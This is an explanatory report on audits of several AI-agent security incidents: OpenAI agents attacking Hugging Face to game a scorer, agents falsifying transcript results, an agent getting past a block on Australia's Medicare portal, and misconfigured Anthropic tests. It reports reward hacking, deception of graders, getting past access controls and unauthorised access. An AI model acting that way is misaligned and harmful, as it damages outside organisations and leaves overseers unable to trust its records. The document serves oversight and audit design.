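Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model that sorts security signals helped to flag it, and that AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. A later technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these from logs the attacking agents had left on a code sandbox they used.

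Those logs did not immediately lead Hugging Face to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI warned Hugging Face about credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. The companies established the connection only by comparing their separately kept records.

The records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Outside investigators who could read the models' reasoning concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's data fit this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93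 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A model's stated reasoning can misrepresent why it acted, but here the agents' messages and actions supported the same conclusion.

### An outside investigation in six days

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment for the assessment. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, states that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

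The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that this set was missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check found that it covered roughly 30 per cent. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Wijk and colleagues substantially rewrote their findings as a result.

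To test whether the larger set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the origin of each.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this, the investigators concluded that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because finding 99 of 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 95.3 per cent under the convention used for the grid prototype's test results. The transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A bank's auditor could use the same method by picking payments at random from the payment system and looking for each one in the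 agent's log.

There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They checked what they could by hand. A partial remedy would be to repeat the main classifications with another developer's model and have people review a random sample of the cases where the results differ.

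### Transcripts that agents had altered

The agents made at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, show false results for some of their commands. Their reasoning indicates that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and wanted to deceive it, although OpenAI was not using one. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones. An earlier search for deception found none of these cases.

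A hash chain would not have exposed the false results, because they were already false when the software recorded them. An auditor would need a second record of what each command did, written by equipment that the agent could not control.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues should then have had that record too. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither published account resolves the difference.

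### What the investigators were not allowed or able to establish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The outside report therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of why staff let the tests continue after the early alerts. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not run new tests on the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the removals they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

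The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would also trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the planned remedies address it, and that this work could take weeks or months.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they could not identify it. Activity fell sharply as a result, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. A usable audit trail would have recorded the cause, whether it was a human override, a machine failure or the end of a scheduled job.

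### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs it, Services Australia, also operated an old website where researchers could obtain aggregate statistics. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending was blocked there and found a way around the block. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next. Dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

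| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to staff starting work on it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From then to confirming the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
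| From the email's arrival to the Prime Minister's office learning of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Other reports date the access to 18 June, because it was still the previous day in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from that date to the notification. Measured in a single time zone, the interval is about 83 days.

Each delay had a different cause. OpenAI learned of the access only when it reviewed past runs after the Hugging Face breach. It then waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. It sent the email to a public tips address that staff checked once a day. A better log would not have shortened any of the delays after 12 August.

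The portal's owner played no part in discovering the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. An institution's own monitoring can therefore fail to detect that an outside agent has entered a system the institution is responsible for.

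According to OpenAI's email, the agent had read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. That finding came from the party responsible for the agent and is only as reliable as the records of the run. The government's forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, could test the finding against evidence from the server.

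The first public account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that on 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

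These discoveries came from a review that OpenAI said covered about 50 petabytes of data, used about 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. The company said it had told over 100 organisations about incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI had stored the evidence of the Medicare access all along, but nobody had examined it.

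Notification was faster in at least one later case. Kwon told the hearing that real-time monitoring had enabled OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. His reported remarks do not make clear whether he counted the 48 hours from the access or from its discovery. In the Medicare case, notification took about 83 days from the access and about 29 days from the discovery.

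### When a test reaches a live system

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests went back to April and that one model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. The earliest test therefore took place at least three months before the disclosure.

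The separation between tests and real systems failed differently in each case. OpenAI had built a barrier around its security tests, and the agents broke through it. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured and could reach real organisations. The Medicare agent needed the internet for its research, so only its own conduct and the portal's defences limited what it did there.

A wrong setting is especially hard for an auditor to spot because the transcript can look like an ordinary test. An agent told to attack a practice computer may follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm if the address belongs to somebody else. The label "test" in a log records only what the staff intended. To establish where the commands arrived, the auditor needs a record of outgoing connections kept by network equipment outside the agent's reach.

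Before a run starts, ordinary software could also try to reach several addresses that should be blocked, and cancel the run if it reaches any of them. OpenAI plans similar automated checks of its barriers. The same precaution would suit a grid operator that tests an agent on a digital twin.

### Knight Capital, 2012

The case of the trading firm Knight Capital shows what investigators can establish with complete records and legal powers. The firm's system for routing share orders did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in an October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

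In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's trading system, but not on the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the new orders activated an old, defective function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

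Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and named an error. Like OpenAI's early alerts, these emails gave a warning before the harm, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Knight also had no procedure for this kind of emergency. Its technologists looked for the fault while the system went on trading. They tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Disconnecting the router first would have limited the loss, though Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the shares it had already traded.

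The SEC could reconstruct Knight's failure almost completely because the program followed fixed instructions, investigators could establish which server ran which code, and every trade had a counterparty with its own records. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### Delay as a measure of an audit system

Evidence can exist for a long time before anybody recognises it, so these cases suggest dividing the detection delay that Nian and colleagues propose measuring. An institution could time four intervals separately: from the action to the first usable evidence, from that evidence to its recognition, from recognition to stopping the system, and from recognition to telling the people affected.

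At Knight, the most important delay was between recognising a problem and stopping it. In the Medicare case, the most important delays were before anyone read the evidence and then before OpenAI told the agency. More detailed logging would not have helped in either case. An institution can measure these delays before a real incident by planting a harmless violation in a test system and timing the response.

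| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Transcripts, agents' messages and Hugging Face's logs | OpenAI's records of past runs | Anthropic's transcripts | Trades, software versions and emails |
| Discovery | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI traced it to its agents about nine days after it began | OpenAI, after up to 54 days | Disclosed at least three months after the earliest test | Knight, during trading |
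| Reconstructed | Most of the agents' actions and messages | The files and settings that the agent reached, by OpenAI's account | Three affected organisations | The fault, the trades and the failed repair |
| Who could stop it | OpenAI's staff, who let an earlier run continue | OpenAI, which did not know | Anthropic | Knight, which had no procedure |
| Still uncertain | What ended many runs on 12 July; whether altered transcripts deceived anyone | Why the government's systems missed it | Whether the review found every case | Little about the cause |

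### Incidents missing from the reports

Detection delay can only be measured for incidents that somebody discovers, so the average can make a poor audit system look better than it is. Suppose a bank's agent causes ten incidents. Staff find four after two days and two after 80 days, and never find the other four. The average delay is 28 days. If staff had also missed the two slow cases, the average would have been two days, even though they would have found fewer incidents.

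Companies that search harder also report more. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs and informed more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government websites. These figures do not show which company's agents misbehave more often, because the models, tests and search methods all differed.

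Case reports also provide little evidence of how often oversight succeeds, because an engineer who rejects a dangerous switching command prevents the event that would have prompted an investigation. Nor can the cases show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, since the Hugging Face agents ran with some safeguards off and none of the agents worked for a bank, hospital or grid operator. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its coding product cut the tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its level in the research set-up, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine that claim.

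Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome this requirement. Mandatory reporting would reveal only the incidents that companies already know about. To find the others, institutions would have to check a random sample of runs that raised no alarm against records from the systems those runs could have reached.
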